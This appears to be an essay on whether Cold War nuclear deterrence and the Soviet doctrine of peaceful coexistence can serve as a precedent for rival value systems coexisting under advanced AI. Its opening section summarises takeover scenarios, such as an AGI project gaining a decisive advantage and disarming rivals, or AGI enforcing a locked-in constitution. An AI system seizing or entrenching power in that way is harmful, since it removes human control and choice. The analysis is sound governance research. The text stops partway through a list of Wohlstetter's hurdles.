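# Cold War nuclear deterrence as a precedent for the coexistence of rival value systems

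## Two rival orders in one world, and the argument drawn from their survival

The Cold War was a rivalry between two blocs of allied states, one led by the United States and the other by the Soviet Union. It began within about two years of the end of the Second World War and lasted until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The two sides competed for territory, allies and military advantage, as earlier great powers had, but they also disagreed about how all people ought to live. They armed opposing sides in wars across Asia, Africa and Latin America and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, yet they never fought a general war against each other, and neither conquered the other. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether a similar balance could let rival value systems coexist when the leading powers have far more capable technology.

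### Two creeds for all humanity

American and West European defenders of liberal capitalism held that every person has rights no government may take away, that governments earn their authority in contested elections, and that private property and markets make people both richer and freer. They meant these principles to apply to everyone. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 while the Soviet Union and its allies abstained, refers to all human beings.

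Marxism-Leninism, the official Soviet doctrine, was just as universal. It held that class conflict drives history through a series of stages, and that capitalism, which depends on exploiting workers and breeds crises and wars, will give way everywhere to socialism and eventually to a classless communist society. A single disciplined party would lead the workers there and had no reason to tolerate competitors. Each creed therefore saw the other's central institution as a wrong done to the people living under it. Marxism-Leninism, for example, regarded private ownership of factories as theft from the workers, while its rival considered it a right.

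In 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities, and the victors in Europe divided Germany between them. President Truman promised help to governments resisting communism in 1947, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin a year later. In 1949 the Western states founded NATO, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and communists won the civil war in China. The Korean War (1950–53) ended close to the line where it had begun. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made peaceful coexistence between the two systems official policy, but later that year his army crushed an uprising in Hungary. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and in October 1962 Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. They then agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and limits on missiles and missile defences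 in 1972. Relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and recovered under Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1987 agreed with Ronald Reagan to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 without a Western invasion.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than they gain from it. For example, a driver who could save £10 by parking illegally, but has a one-in-five chance of a £100 fine, faces an expected fine of £20 and so pays for a space. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them, such as a missile attack on bombers still on the runway. A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike, for example with missile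 submarines that stay hidden at sea when every base on land has been destroyed. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which both sides have a secure second strike.

Imposing an order means replacing another society's political and economic system by force or the threat of force. The Soviet Union did this in Poland after 1945, where communists took power under Red Army occupation. Both superpowers coerced smaller countries during the Cold War, so the claim that neither imposed its order on the other applies only to the two blocs as wholes.

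### Who keeps the peace while humanity decides

One reason to revisit this history is the long reflection, a proposal by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* describes it as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking any irreversible step, such as locking in one set of values or spreading across the stars. Ord's figure is "centuries (or more)", according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*.

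A debate that long needs protection from its own participants. A party that expects to lose the argument, or feels sure it already knows the answer, has a motive to settle the matter by force, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain) might supply the means. MacAskill's list of what a well-placed society needs includes the ability to avoid war, enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements, and a wide variety of possible futures. These aims can conflict. The *Long reflection* entry records a similar objection, that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open trade off against each other at every stage, so it may make little sense to plan for safety first and reflection second. An authority strong enough to remove every danger may have already settled who rules, which is the most important question, before the reflection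 starts.

One answer is to accept that authority and try to make it a good one. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gave the idea its usual name. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to effectively control the major features of its domain. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A singleton need not be intrusive. Bostrom imagines one that enforces only a few background conditions, such as security, while the people inside it pursue goals as varied as those in a liberal state. Its main attraction is that it can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It would end arms races, which are costly even when they stop short of war, and it could prevent a race to colonise space that would use up the resources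 being competed for. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to states.

The strongest argument for a stable monopoly on force is that, without one, hostile powers would have to go on arming through every advance in AI. The balance between them would last only if no power ever gained a large enough lead to disarm the rest, or if every power that did chose not to use it. Suppose that a balance has a one per cent chance of breaking down in any given year. It then has a 64 per cent chance of lasting 45 years, roughly the length of the Cold War, and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three centuries. The one per cent is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. A constant yearly risk that looks tolerable over one lifetime makes breakdown very likely over the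 span of a long reflection. Supporters of a monopoly can add that its mandate may be narrow. AI systems that only keep the peace and prevent anyone from building more dangerous ones need far less wisdom than a system that decides what the future should contain.

A guardian could also arise without a treaty, and without anybody planning it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a set of notes that the research organisation Forethought calls work in progress, sketches how this could happen. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would decide whose instructions that AI follows. If the AI then improved itself quickly enough, the project would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and could disarm other militaries or block rival AI programmes. Forethought calls the details speculative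 and says the outcome depends on how fast, how long and how concentrated the acceleration is. It adds that other countries might prevent this by threatening war, or by cutting off components essential to making chips, until the leader shared its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI.

The other answer, a balance in which no party can win, begins with such threats. Its supporters worry most about a guardian that turns out badly, and Bostrom himself supplied much of their case. He argues that when one state among many stagnates or adopts ruinous policies, its competitors overtake it, its people leave, ideas arrive from abroad, and the example of happier societies encourages reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so it would face none of these pressures.

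AI makes this worry more serious because it may remove the ordinary ways in which regimes decay. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI with the goal of enforcing the constitution and put the army and police, by then largely AIs and robots, under the constitution's control. It would store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. Rulers who lived indefinitely, or who designed their own successors, would not need these arrangements. A global dictator would also never have to justify a moral view to an equal who disagreed, which matters a good deal if the purpose is reflection.

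Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses toy models to estimate that the best number of powerholders is ten thousand to a million, each as different from the others as two randomly chosen living people, though by its own account the figures rest on guesses. For the quality of reflection alone, most of the gain comes from going from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, or from one ideologically uniform group to several. A world of two blocs would capture at most a little of that gain, and only if the rivals argued with each other instead of talking only to their own admirers. More powerholders also raise the risk of conflict and the chance that one of them wants to destroy what the others value.

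When the powers are AIs, having several of them may help in a different way. *The Polarity Problem* argues that humanity might survive among several superintelligent systems even if only a critical mass of them shared human interests, and that people could still matter as members of a coalition, much as small states do. With a single system, everything depends on it. However, several systems might fight wars in which people become civilian casualties. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives these two kinds of future religious names and observes that, until recently, most discussion assumed a single controlling AI.

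The choice is less stark than these names suggest. Forethought describes a treaty between two powers that would bind all their military and police AIs to its terms and let each side inspect the other's systems. Such a treaty would work like a guardian while leaving two governments in place. A balance can also freeze the future. If defence became permanently easier than attack, in space for instance, whoever held territory at the start could keep it for good. In Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critic of MacAskill rejects the idea that diversity of values has to come with permanent war. He wants more attention paid to institutions that prevent empire and sustain differences between cultures, and complains that MacAskill ignores them and treats technology as the cause of lock-in. On that view, a balance of terror would be only one way to protect pluralism, and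 perhaps a poor one.

### The argument from precedent

In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseen happened, the century would end in one of three ways: human extinction, a collapse of population and a return to barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. It ended in none of them. People who doubt that the world needs a guardian can point to that result, and their argument, set out in full, has five premises:

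1. Both blocs wanted to spread their order to the rest of the world.
2. Neither bloc imposed its order on the other.
3. Deterrence, arms control and the doctrine of peaceful coexistence explain why.
4. The result was a pluralism worth having.
5. The conditions that produced it would recur among AI-empowered actors, meaning states, firms, groups or AI systems whose power rests largely on advanced AI.

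The conclusion is that deterrence-based pluralism could protect a long reflection that has no guardian. Under this kind of pluralism, rival value systems coexist because each can inflict too much harm on the others for conquest to be worthwhile.

If "could" means only that such coexistence is possible, the argument needs little more than the historical record. Two powers with universal ambitions held the means of mass destruction for decades, and the world did not have to choose between Russell's outcomes. That refutes the claim that a single authority is logically necessary. To justify relying on a balance, the argument must also show what caused the peace and that the cause will be present again, which is harder. If the two sides avoided war because they were exhausted after 1945, cautious by temperament or lucky, similar arsenals would not be enough to reproduce the peace. If Soviet leaders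 never seriously wanted to conquer the West, deterrence had less to prevent. Whether the pluralism was worth having also depends on whom one asks, since a Hungarian in 1956 and a West German in 1970 lived under the same balance but might have judged it differently.

A further weakness is that the precedent lasted about four and a half decades and ended when one of the two orders collapsed from within. The proposal it supports would need to last for centuries, and its supporters presumably hope that no party will disappear before the debate is over.

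### What nuclear analogies do in AI governance

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to discuss AI governance, found by searching academic databases, preprints and policy reports in English. It sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation.

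The argument from precedent appears in works on international security. Hatz reports that Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could allow rival AI powers to coexist relatively peacefully. She presents this alongside the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

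Nuclear history also includes a failed attempt to create a guardian. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, nations would have surrendered atomic technology to an international body with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not see a scheme as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. A common authority had proved unacceptable, so the two sides were left with the balance of the following decades. Anyone proposing a guardian for AI would face similar suspicion.

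Critics of these comparisons point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, much of it is software that is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts nearly all of this but still defends the comparisons, because she thinks the analogy is useful even without a close match. It gives analysts a developed vocabulary for deterrence and stability. It helps them anticipate what is likely to fail, partly through the differences between the two cases. It also makes bold proposals respectable, since serious people once made equally bold ones.

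Her defence is persuasive for those uses, but the argument from precedent, unlike them, depends on similarity, because it uses an outcome in one domain to predict the same outcome in another. The critics' list therefore applies to it in full. Two limits that Hatz takes from earlier authors also count against it. Ord points out that history offers no counterfactuals, so nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to see whether the peace holds. Zaidi and Dafoe add that there is only one case to learn from and that the surviving record of it may be biased.

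## Peaceful coexistence as a doctrine: what each side promised and what it reserved

People who cite the Cold War as a precedent give part of the credit for the long peace to the Soviet doctrine of peaceful coexistence. The doctrine was that states with different social systems can avoid war while their struggle goes on by other means. Soviet leaders appealed to the idea for about seventy years, and what they meant by it changed with the Soviet Union's strength and weapons.

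### From a breathing space to "no third choice"

Lenin treated peaceful coexistence as a pause in a war he expected to resume. In March 1918 his government bought peace from Germany at Brest-Litovsk by giving up a huge part of the western Russian Empire. In a report that spring, reproduced in *Lenin on the Soviet Foreign Policy* on the communist website Politsturm, he promised every possible diplomatic effort to prolong this "brief and unstable respite". He argued that each extra month strengthened Soviet power and prepared the country for a decisive battle if outsiders attacked. In December 1920 he looked back on the bargain with satisfaction, saying that Germany had gained only several million poods of grain (a pood is about 16 kilograms) and had caught Bolshevism along with it, while the Soviet side had gained time to start forming the Red Army.

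Lenin was giving up, for the moment, a fight he could not win, but he still expected world revolution. In 1919 he told his party that it was unthinkable for the Soviet republic to exist beside imperialist states for long, and that one side or the other must triumph after a series of frightful collisions. The next year he told an American journalist that peace required only that American capitalists leave Russia alone. Later Communists could quote him in support of either conflict or coexistence.

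At the Twentieth Party Congress in February 1956, Khrushchev presented peaceful coexistence as a principle rather than a pause. His report opens the collection *On Peaceful Co-existence* (1961). Lenin had held that imperialism makes wars inevitable. Khrushchev argued that this thesis belonged to a time when imperialism covered the world and its opponents were weak. The socialist camp now had the means to stop an aggressor, so war was no longer "fatalistically inevitable", although its economic causes would last as long as capitalism did. He also renounced the export of revolution by armed force, but not revolution itself. Some countries might reach socialism through a parliamentary majority, but where capitalists commanded a large army and police force he expected a sharp revolutionary struggle, and in a number of countries a violent one. He held that the Communist Party had to lead in either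 case.

The U.S. State Department's historians describe Khrushchev as reversing Stalin's assumption that war with the West was inevitable. *The Communist Doctrine of the Inevitability of War* (1963), an article in a political science journal, disputes that account. Lenin's theory of imperialism predicted wars among capitalist states, and Stalin reaffirmed this prediction in 1952 while playing down the danger of war between the capitalist and socialist camps. On this reading, Khrushchev conflated these two kinds of war and took credit for dropping a claim that the theory of imperialism had never contained.

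Khrushchev (1959) addressed Americans directly in *On peaceful coexistence*, an article for the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He compared the two systems to neighbours who dislike each other but must live side by side, since neither can drive the other out. They could get on or fight the most destructive war in history, he wrote, and there was "no third choice". States that accepted coexistence would repudiate war as a way of settling disputes, respect each other's territory and sovereignty, and trade on equal terms. They would also keep out of each other's internal affairs, which ruled out any attempt to change another country's system of government.

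Khrushchev, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, still expected the laws of history to bring communism everywhere, though his readers were free to expect the opposite. He predicted that socialist countries would produce slightly more than half of the world's output once their current Seven-Year Plans were complete, and said people could judge for themselves which system was better.

Khrushchev gave two reasons to trust his promise of peaceful coexistence. The first was that a socialist state has no class that profits from war, which, if true, would make its peacefulness permanent. The second was that no country could protect itself from a crushing blow in a world war. That reason holds only as long as the weapons can deliver such a blow, and it applies equally to a state with no peaceful intentions.

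In a January 1961 speech to party theorists in Moscow, published as *For New Victories for the World Communist Movement* (1963), Khrushchov said that Communists opposed both world wars and local wars between states. A world war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and a local war, such as the British, French and Israeli attack on Egypt in 1956, might grow into one. But the doctrine allowed wars of national liberation, which he promised Communists would support "wholeheartedly and without reservations". He called the Algerian war against France sacred. He described coexistence itself as "a form of intense economic, political and ideological struggle" between the working class and imperialism. The worldwide victory of socialism, he said, was no longer far off and did not require a war between countries.

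John F. Kennedy, who took office two weeks later, made his advisers study the speech. American intelligence analysts, writing in the State Department's *Current Intelligence Weekly Review*, expected a more aggressive Soviet programme in colonial areas. They noted that Khrushchev would not say how much risk he would take to support it, and that he insisted uprisings must not become wars between states.

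Khrushchev's government renounced interference in other countries in 1959, and he saw no contradiction in arming rebels in 1961. In his view, a people fighting colonial rulers or a corrupt regime propped up from abroad was exercising self-determination. But this reasoning let the state that armed the rebels decide which rebels represented the people and which governments were puppets.

### An American critic and a Chinese one

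The American diplomat George Kennan replied in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*. His writings of 1946 and 1947 had supplied the rationale for containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion. *Peaceful Coexistence* (Kennan, 1960) first disputed the claim that the Soviet state had believed in coexistence since its foundation. Kennan pointed out that Lenin had regarded himself as a leader of international socialism, and that in October 1918 he had told Russian workers to prepare for their greatest sacrifices on behalf of revolution abroad. He also recalled how Moscow had used foreign Communist parties under Stalin. Kennan was right about the history, and Lenin's 1919 remark that coexistence was unthinkable for long supports his case better than the quotations he chose.

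He declined to call Khrushchev insincere, although he doubted that all the other Soviet leaders, or the Chinese, shared Khrushchev's outlook. The Soviet attitude might have changed since 1917, he wrote, but nobody could believe it had never needed to change. If Soviet leaders believed what they told their own people about Western wickedness, he argued, they could hardly expect to live in peace with the West. If they did not believe it, they were deceiving their people, and foreigners had no reason to trust them. The first half of this dilemma is weaker, because a government can think its rival evil and still prefer coexistence to mutual destruction.

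Kennan's most serious objection concerned Eastern Europe. Small, disciplined Communist parties had taken power there with Soviet troops present or close by, mostly without a conventional invasion, and Khrushchev was now inviting the West to accept the outcome as settled. Kennan asked how many other peoples could be taken over in the same way, by means short of war, under the rules of coexistence. He observed that there is peace in any well-disciplined prison. His objection applies to the doctrine generally, because a promise not to wage war does not rule out threats or the seizure of power by a trained minority, and the promise of non-interference is hard to enforce against either.

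Kennan also conceded that the Soviet system in Russia was home-grown and that changing it was no business of the United States. He thought Western people cared more about political freedom than about private ownership, and could accept drastic changes in the ownership of industry without feeling defeated, provided that their parliaments and courts survived. He pointed out that Tsarist Russia and the United States had lived without hostilities for more than a century despite opposed political ideas. This comparison makes the prospects for coexistence look better than they were, because the tsars, unlike Soviet leaders, never claimed that history would bring their system to the United States.

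The Chinese Communist Party attacked the Soviet doctrine from the opposite side. *Peaceful Coexistence* (1963), published that December in the party's newspaper, People's Daily, and its theoretical journal, Red Flag, accused Khrushchev of capitulating to the class enemy. It accepted coexistence between states, citing the Five Principles that China had put forward in 1954, which included non-aggression and non-interference. But it objected that Soviet leaders had made coexistence the general line of foreign policy for all socialist countries and a strategy for Communist parties everywhere. It argued that an oppressed class or nation cannot coexist with its oppressors, and that socialist states owe the oppressed their help. It also argued that imperialists had not been converted and accepted a truce only when war was too risky for them.

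The charge that the Soviet Union betrayed revolutionary movements goes too far, given what Khrushchev had promised in 1961 and the Soviet weapons that reached Cuba and later North Vietnam. The critics had a better case about Soviet priorities. A government that puts avoiding nuclear war first will sacrifice a revolution when the two conflict, as Fidel Castro found in October 1962, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba without consulting him.

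People's Daily and Red Flag also read American aims quite accurately, although they chose quotations to suit their case. They quoted the hope of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, that within a decade or a generation Russia would have rulers who answered to their people and had given up their worldwide ambitions. They also quoted Kennedy asking Moscow to abandon the plan of communising the world. They concluded that American leaders, too, saw coexistence as a way to win.

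### Containment, rollback and the line neither army crossed

American policy combined restraint and ambition in a similar way. Containment meant stopping the spread of Soviet power without attacking it where it was already established. Kennan had predicted in 1947 that the Soviet Union would either mellow or break up if its expansion was blocked for long enough. Rollback meant pushing communism out of countries it already held. Supporters of both wanted Soviet rule to recede but disagreed about how long to wait and how much force to use.

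NSC-68, a secret policy paper that officials under Paul Nitze completed in April 1950, aimed to check and roll back the Kremlin's drive for domination and to foster a fundamental change in the Soviet system. It rejected preventive war, even though the Soviet Union had tested only one atomic bomb. Nitze's group doubted that an American attack would force a surrender, since Soviet armies could still overrun much of Eurasia, and thought most Americans would find such a war morally repugnant. They instead recommended a rapid military and economic build-up. They expected pressure from a position of strength to persuade Soviet leaders to change course, and the system's internal weaknesses to complete the change.

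Later that year the United States tried rollback by force in Korea. American-led troops crossed the 38th parallel to reunify the country, and a Chinese army drove them back. In the 1952 election campaign Republicans denounced containment as negative, futile and immoral, and Dulles talked of liberating captive peoples. Once in office, Eisenhower had three teams of officials argue for rival strategies, including rollback, in an exercise called Project Solarium, but he stayed close to containment. His government sent no troops when East German workers rebelled in June 1953 or when Hungarians did in 1956.

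In July 1959 Congress passed a resolution that still called for the liberation of the "captive nations", including several republics of the Soviet Union itself. Khrushchev asked how its sponsors would react if the Mexican parliament demanded freedom for Texas, Arizona and California, and warned that armed intervention would bring immediate retaliation.

In practice, American governments gave up using their armies inside the Soviet sphere in Europe while still hoping that the sphere would dissolve. They reserved the freedom to act elsewhere. The Central Intelligence Agency helped overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954 that American officials considered vulnerable to communism. Kennan's assurance that the United States did not obstruct other countries' social choices fits Western Europe far better than Iran or Guatemala.

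### The same words in 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on 29 May 1972, three days after they signed the ABM Treaty on missile defences. The document set out twelve short principles but provided no means of enforcing them.

In the first of the Basic Principles signed in 1972, both governments accepted that in the nuclear age they had no alternative to "peaceful coexistence". Differences of ideology and social system would not prevent normal relations based on sovereignty, equality, non-interference and mutual advantage. Because President Nixon had signed a document containing the Soviet phrase, Soviet officials could read it as recognition of their doctrine and of their standing as an equal. The American side mostly meant that both countries had to avoid nuclear war, and did not attach a theory of history to the phrase.

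The second principle was the most contentious. The two sides promised to avoid military confrontations, exercise restraint and negotiate. They agreed that attempts to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other", directly or indirectly, were inconsistent with these aims. They would respect each other's security interests on the basis of equality and renounce the threat or use of force. Americans hoped that this would discourage Soviet gains in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. But Soviet leaders held that revolutions grew out of conditions inside a country, so helping one took nothing that rightfully belonged to the United States. They also took equality to mean that they could have clients and influence around the world as the Americans did, and that the Americans would stop bargaining from strength.

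Under the third of the Basic Principles they signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a special responsibility, shared with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, to prevent conflicts that would raise tension. They also promised to promote conditions in which no country suffered outside interference. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders knew war was near and had flown out the families of their personnel days earlier, without giving the American government a clear warning. Henry Kissinger used the diplomacy that followed to draw Egypt away from the Soviet Union. Each side had grounds to accuse the other of seeking unilateral advantage.

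The fourth to tenth principles dealt with cooperation. In order, they committed the two governments to honour existing agreements, hold regular exchanges, including summits, work to limit arms, with general and complete disarmament as the ultimate goal, expand trade, scientific work and cultural contacts, and set up joint commissions where useful. The two sides disagreed about what the trade principle meant. Soviet officials expected trade as part of normal relations between equals, but in 1974 Congress tied trade benefits to freer emigration. The Soviet government called this interference in its internal affairs and refused to bring the trade agreement into force.

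In the eleventh principle, both sides disclaimed any special rights or advantages in world affairs and recognised the sovereign equality of all states. Taken literally, this would have ended the Soviet claim to a right to defend socialism in neighbouring countries by force, which Brezhnev had used to justify the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. It would also have obliged the Nixon administration to stop working against Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president of Chile. Neither government read it that way. The twelfth principle left earlier obligations to other countries untouched, which preserved both alliance systems.

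Angola showed how this ambiguity could cause mistrust. In 1975 and 1976 Cuban troops with Soviet weapons helped one of three rival movements take power there, while the United States secretly funded its opponents. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had cheated. Brezhnev told his party's congress in February 1976 that détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers, did not and could not abolish the laws of class struggle. The Soviet constitution of 1977 listed peaceful coexistence and support for national liberation as foreign policy aims in the same article. Khrushchev's public definition of peaceful coexistence in 1961 had already allowed for such support.

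### Gorbachev drops the class struggle

Gorbachev changed the Soviet definition of peaceful coexistence. The party programme of 1961 had called it a specific form of class struggle, and the revised programme of 1986 left those words out. Gorbachev explained in *Perestroika* (1987) that he and his colleagues no longer thought they could keep that wording, because nuclear weapons had given all classes an overriding common interest in survival. His "new thinking" also included the idea that neither superpower could make itself secure by making the other insecure.

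The change met resistance. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Soviet diplomats that the struggle between the two systems was no longer the decisive tendency of the age. Yegor Ligachev, then the second most powerful man in the party, replied publicly within weeks that international relations had a class character. By the end of September he had lost responsibility for ideology. In December Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that freedom of choice was a universal principle with no exceptions, that ideology should not govern relations between states, and that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men.

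He added that he was not giving up his convictions and did not expect anyone else to give up theirs. He remained a socialist, but he no longer treated Soviet foreign policy as a means of securing socialism's victory. *Soviet Foreign Policy*, a hostile essay from the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, presents the whole policy as an effort to integrate the Soviet economy into world capitalism on behalf of a self-interested bureaucracy. This account of his motives is partisan, but it points to economic pressures that his own explanation leaves out. The Soviet economy was struggling, and competing with the United States around the world was expensive.

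### Whether the doctrine restrained anyone

People can renounce war as a means of spreading their creed and still want it to spread everywhere. Khrushchev did so explicitly, and American governments did much the same in Europe by their conduct. Soviet professions of peace are therefore no evidence against the first premise of the argument from precedent, that each bloc wanted to spread its order. But renouncing war was easier because each side expected to win without one. Khrushchev relied on the laws of history, and Dulles on gradual change inside Russia. A party that expects to lose a peaceful competition has less reason to accept its terms. Gorbachev's generation came close to expecting defeat and accepted the terms anyway, though the older doctrine gave them no reason to.

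The order of events in the 1950s suggests that the weapons came first and the doctrine followed. In March 1954, seven months after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said that an atomic world war would destroy world civilisation. *The Communist Doctrine of the Inevitability of War* recounts that he had to retract this within weeks and say that only capitalism would perish. Khrushchev, who was among his opponents, argued two years later that the strength of the socialist camp could prevent war, which was Malenkov's theory of deterrence. By 1960 the party's main theoretical journal was printing something close to Malenkov's original warning. If war was inevitable and would wipe out the human species, socialism could never triumph, so the party had to give up its belief that war was inevitable. American officials who assessed the 1956 congress for the State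 Department recorded that Soviet leaders presented coexistence as "the only alternative" to nuclear war.

The doctrine did little to restrain a state that faced no opposing weapons. Despite its promise of non-interference, the Soviet Union sent tanks into Budapest nine months after the congress. Defenders of the doctrine could reply that it applied only between different social systems, but this left the smaller socialist states without its protection.

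Still, a written doctrine can affect what leaders are able to do. Malenkov's humiliation shows that even a prime minister could not safely say something obvious if it contradicted official theory. After 1956 a Soviet leader could negotiate with capitalists and call it Leninism. Some officers took the new language seriously enough to object. In 1957 a Colonel Fedorov complained in the army newspaper that propagandists were dwelling on the chance of preventing war and neglecting the danger of one. Khrushchev also kept to the doctrine even though it led to a bitter public quarrel with China, which he had little reason to do if it was only for show.

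The late 1980s offer the best evidence that ideas helped restrain the superpowers. The two sides had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other both in 1968, when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and in 1989, when Soviet troops stayed in their barracks as the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. In both years the arsenals deterred American intervention and left the decision about Eastern Europe to Moscow, so they cannot by themselves explain why Moscow chose differently in 1989. The Soviet economy had weakened as the doctrine changed, however, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

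## Assured retaliation: how mutual vulnerability makes conquest irrational

In 1959 Khrushchev told American readers that no country could shield itself from a crushing blow in a world war. American strategists had been studying what would follow if no country could since 1946. Leaders have always feared losing wars, but many have started them because they expected to win. The argument from precedent therefore depends on there being a reason for a state not to attack even when it expects to win.

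### From winning wars to averting them

Within a year of Hiroshima, the strategist Bernard Brodie gave a reason not to attack a rival that has atomic bombs, in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946). Bombers took years to wear Germany down in the Second World War, and its defenders used that time to shoot down many of them. A few aircraft with atomic bombs could destroy a city in a day, leaving a defender no time to adapt. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, concluded that it was a weapon for aggressors, who would benefit from surprise and terror. Brodie replied that this is true only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. A state gains little by destroying its rival's cities if it loses its own a few hours or days later. Even if it won, it would suffer far more destruction than Germany did in defeat.

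Brodie concluded that armed forces, whose chief purpose had been to win wars, must now exist chiefly to avert them. He argued that the United States first had to guarantee that it could retaliate in kind after an attack. A good chance of retaliation, or even an attacker's belief in one, would be enough without certainty. He also thought it would matter relatively little which side had more bombs, since the weaker side could still do incalculable damage.

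Brodie did not expect the bomb to abolish war. People in the 1930s had loathed war more than any earlier generation, he thought, and it came anyway because irresponsible dictators and their generals believed that aggression would bring them few losses. Nobody could rule out another such dictator, but the prospect of retaliation might at least change the generals' minds. A bomb that only one side possessed would encourage aggression. One of the worst situations Brodie could imagine was one state secretly building atomic weapons after the world had agreed to ban them.

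He dismissed the worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it. There were only two or three first-rank powers, and he thought that no attack would come without obvious hostility beforehand. His confidence on this point depended on the small number of powers as well as on the weapon.

### Hurting an enemy without defeating its army

To explain what the bomb had changed, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army that seizes a province uses brute force and needs no cooperation from the people it drives out. A kidnapper uses coercion, because he gets his money only if the family decides to pay. Coercion therefore requires a victim who has something to lose, understands the demand, and believes that complying will prevent the harm. A government that would attack regardless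 of how its rival behaved could not coerce that rival.

Opposing armies can cancel each other out, since only one can overpower the other. Two countries can still ruin each other, because the suffering of one does not reduce the suffering of the other.

For most of history, an army had to win before it could do its worst harm to the enemy's people. Ancient conquerors killed or enslaved a population after taking its city, and the Allies of the First World War could not inflict decisive suffering on German civilians until they had beaten the German army. Schelling thought people could already kill on this scale without nuclear weapons. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he thought the United States could have exterminated its population with ordinary bombs, blockade and invasion, given enough time and persistence. Nuclear weapons made such destruction quick and possible before either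 side had won, so a country that has them can destroy the winner's population even while its own army is losing.

Mutual vulnerability undermined the usual reasons for conquest. Schelling thought it practically impossible for the United States to occupy the Soviet Union and use its economy, unless threats of disaster made the Russians comply. He doubted that the Soviet Union could conquer West Germany in any meaningful sense, though nobody doubted that it could devastate the country. Winning a war no longer protected the victor's own cities and might leave little worth ruling.

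Retaliation, unlike defence, does not block an attack. As Schelling pointed out, a hundred million Russian deaths would do nothing to stop a Soviet attack already under way. The threat of retaliation is useful only if the attacker foresees it and holds back.

### Why having the bomb was not enough

Schelling compared nuclear powers to two gunfighters in a Western town. Each can kill the other, but usually only the slower one dies. He thought less deadly guns, which let a wounded man shoot back, might make both more careful. Nuclear weapons are dangerous in the same way if one side can destroy the other's weapons before they leave the ground.

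In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) of RAND, a research organisation that advised the U.S. Air Force, argued that the central problem of deterrence was keeping a secure second strike. A country could deter an attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one to retaliate. Churchill, Kennan and most writers on defence believed that neither side would dare to attack once both had nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter pointed out that a single out-of-date atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete aircraft, might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground. He concluded that matching the enemy's weapons one for one was the wrong aim.

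Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs, aggression would be madness. Wohlstetter calculated that if the ten bombers stood at separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. The attacker could aim a thousand missiles at each bomber, so each missile would need only about a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target.

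Survival was only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force:

1. It has to operate safely in peacetime, at a cost the country can afford.
2. It has to survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders have to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. Its aircraft or missiles have to reach enemy territory.
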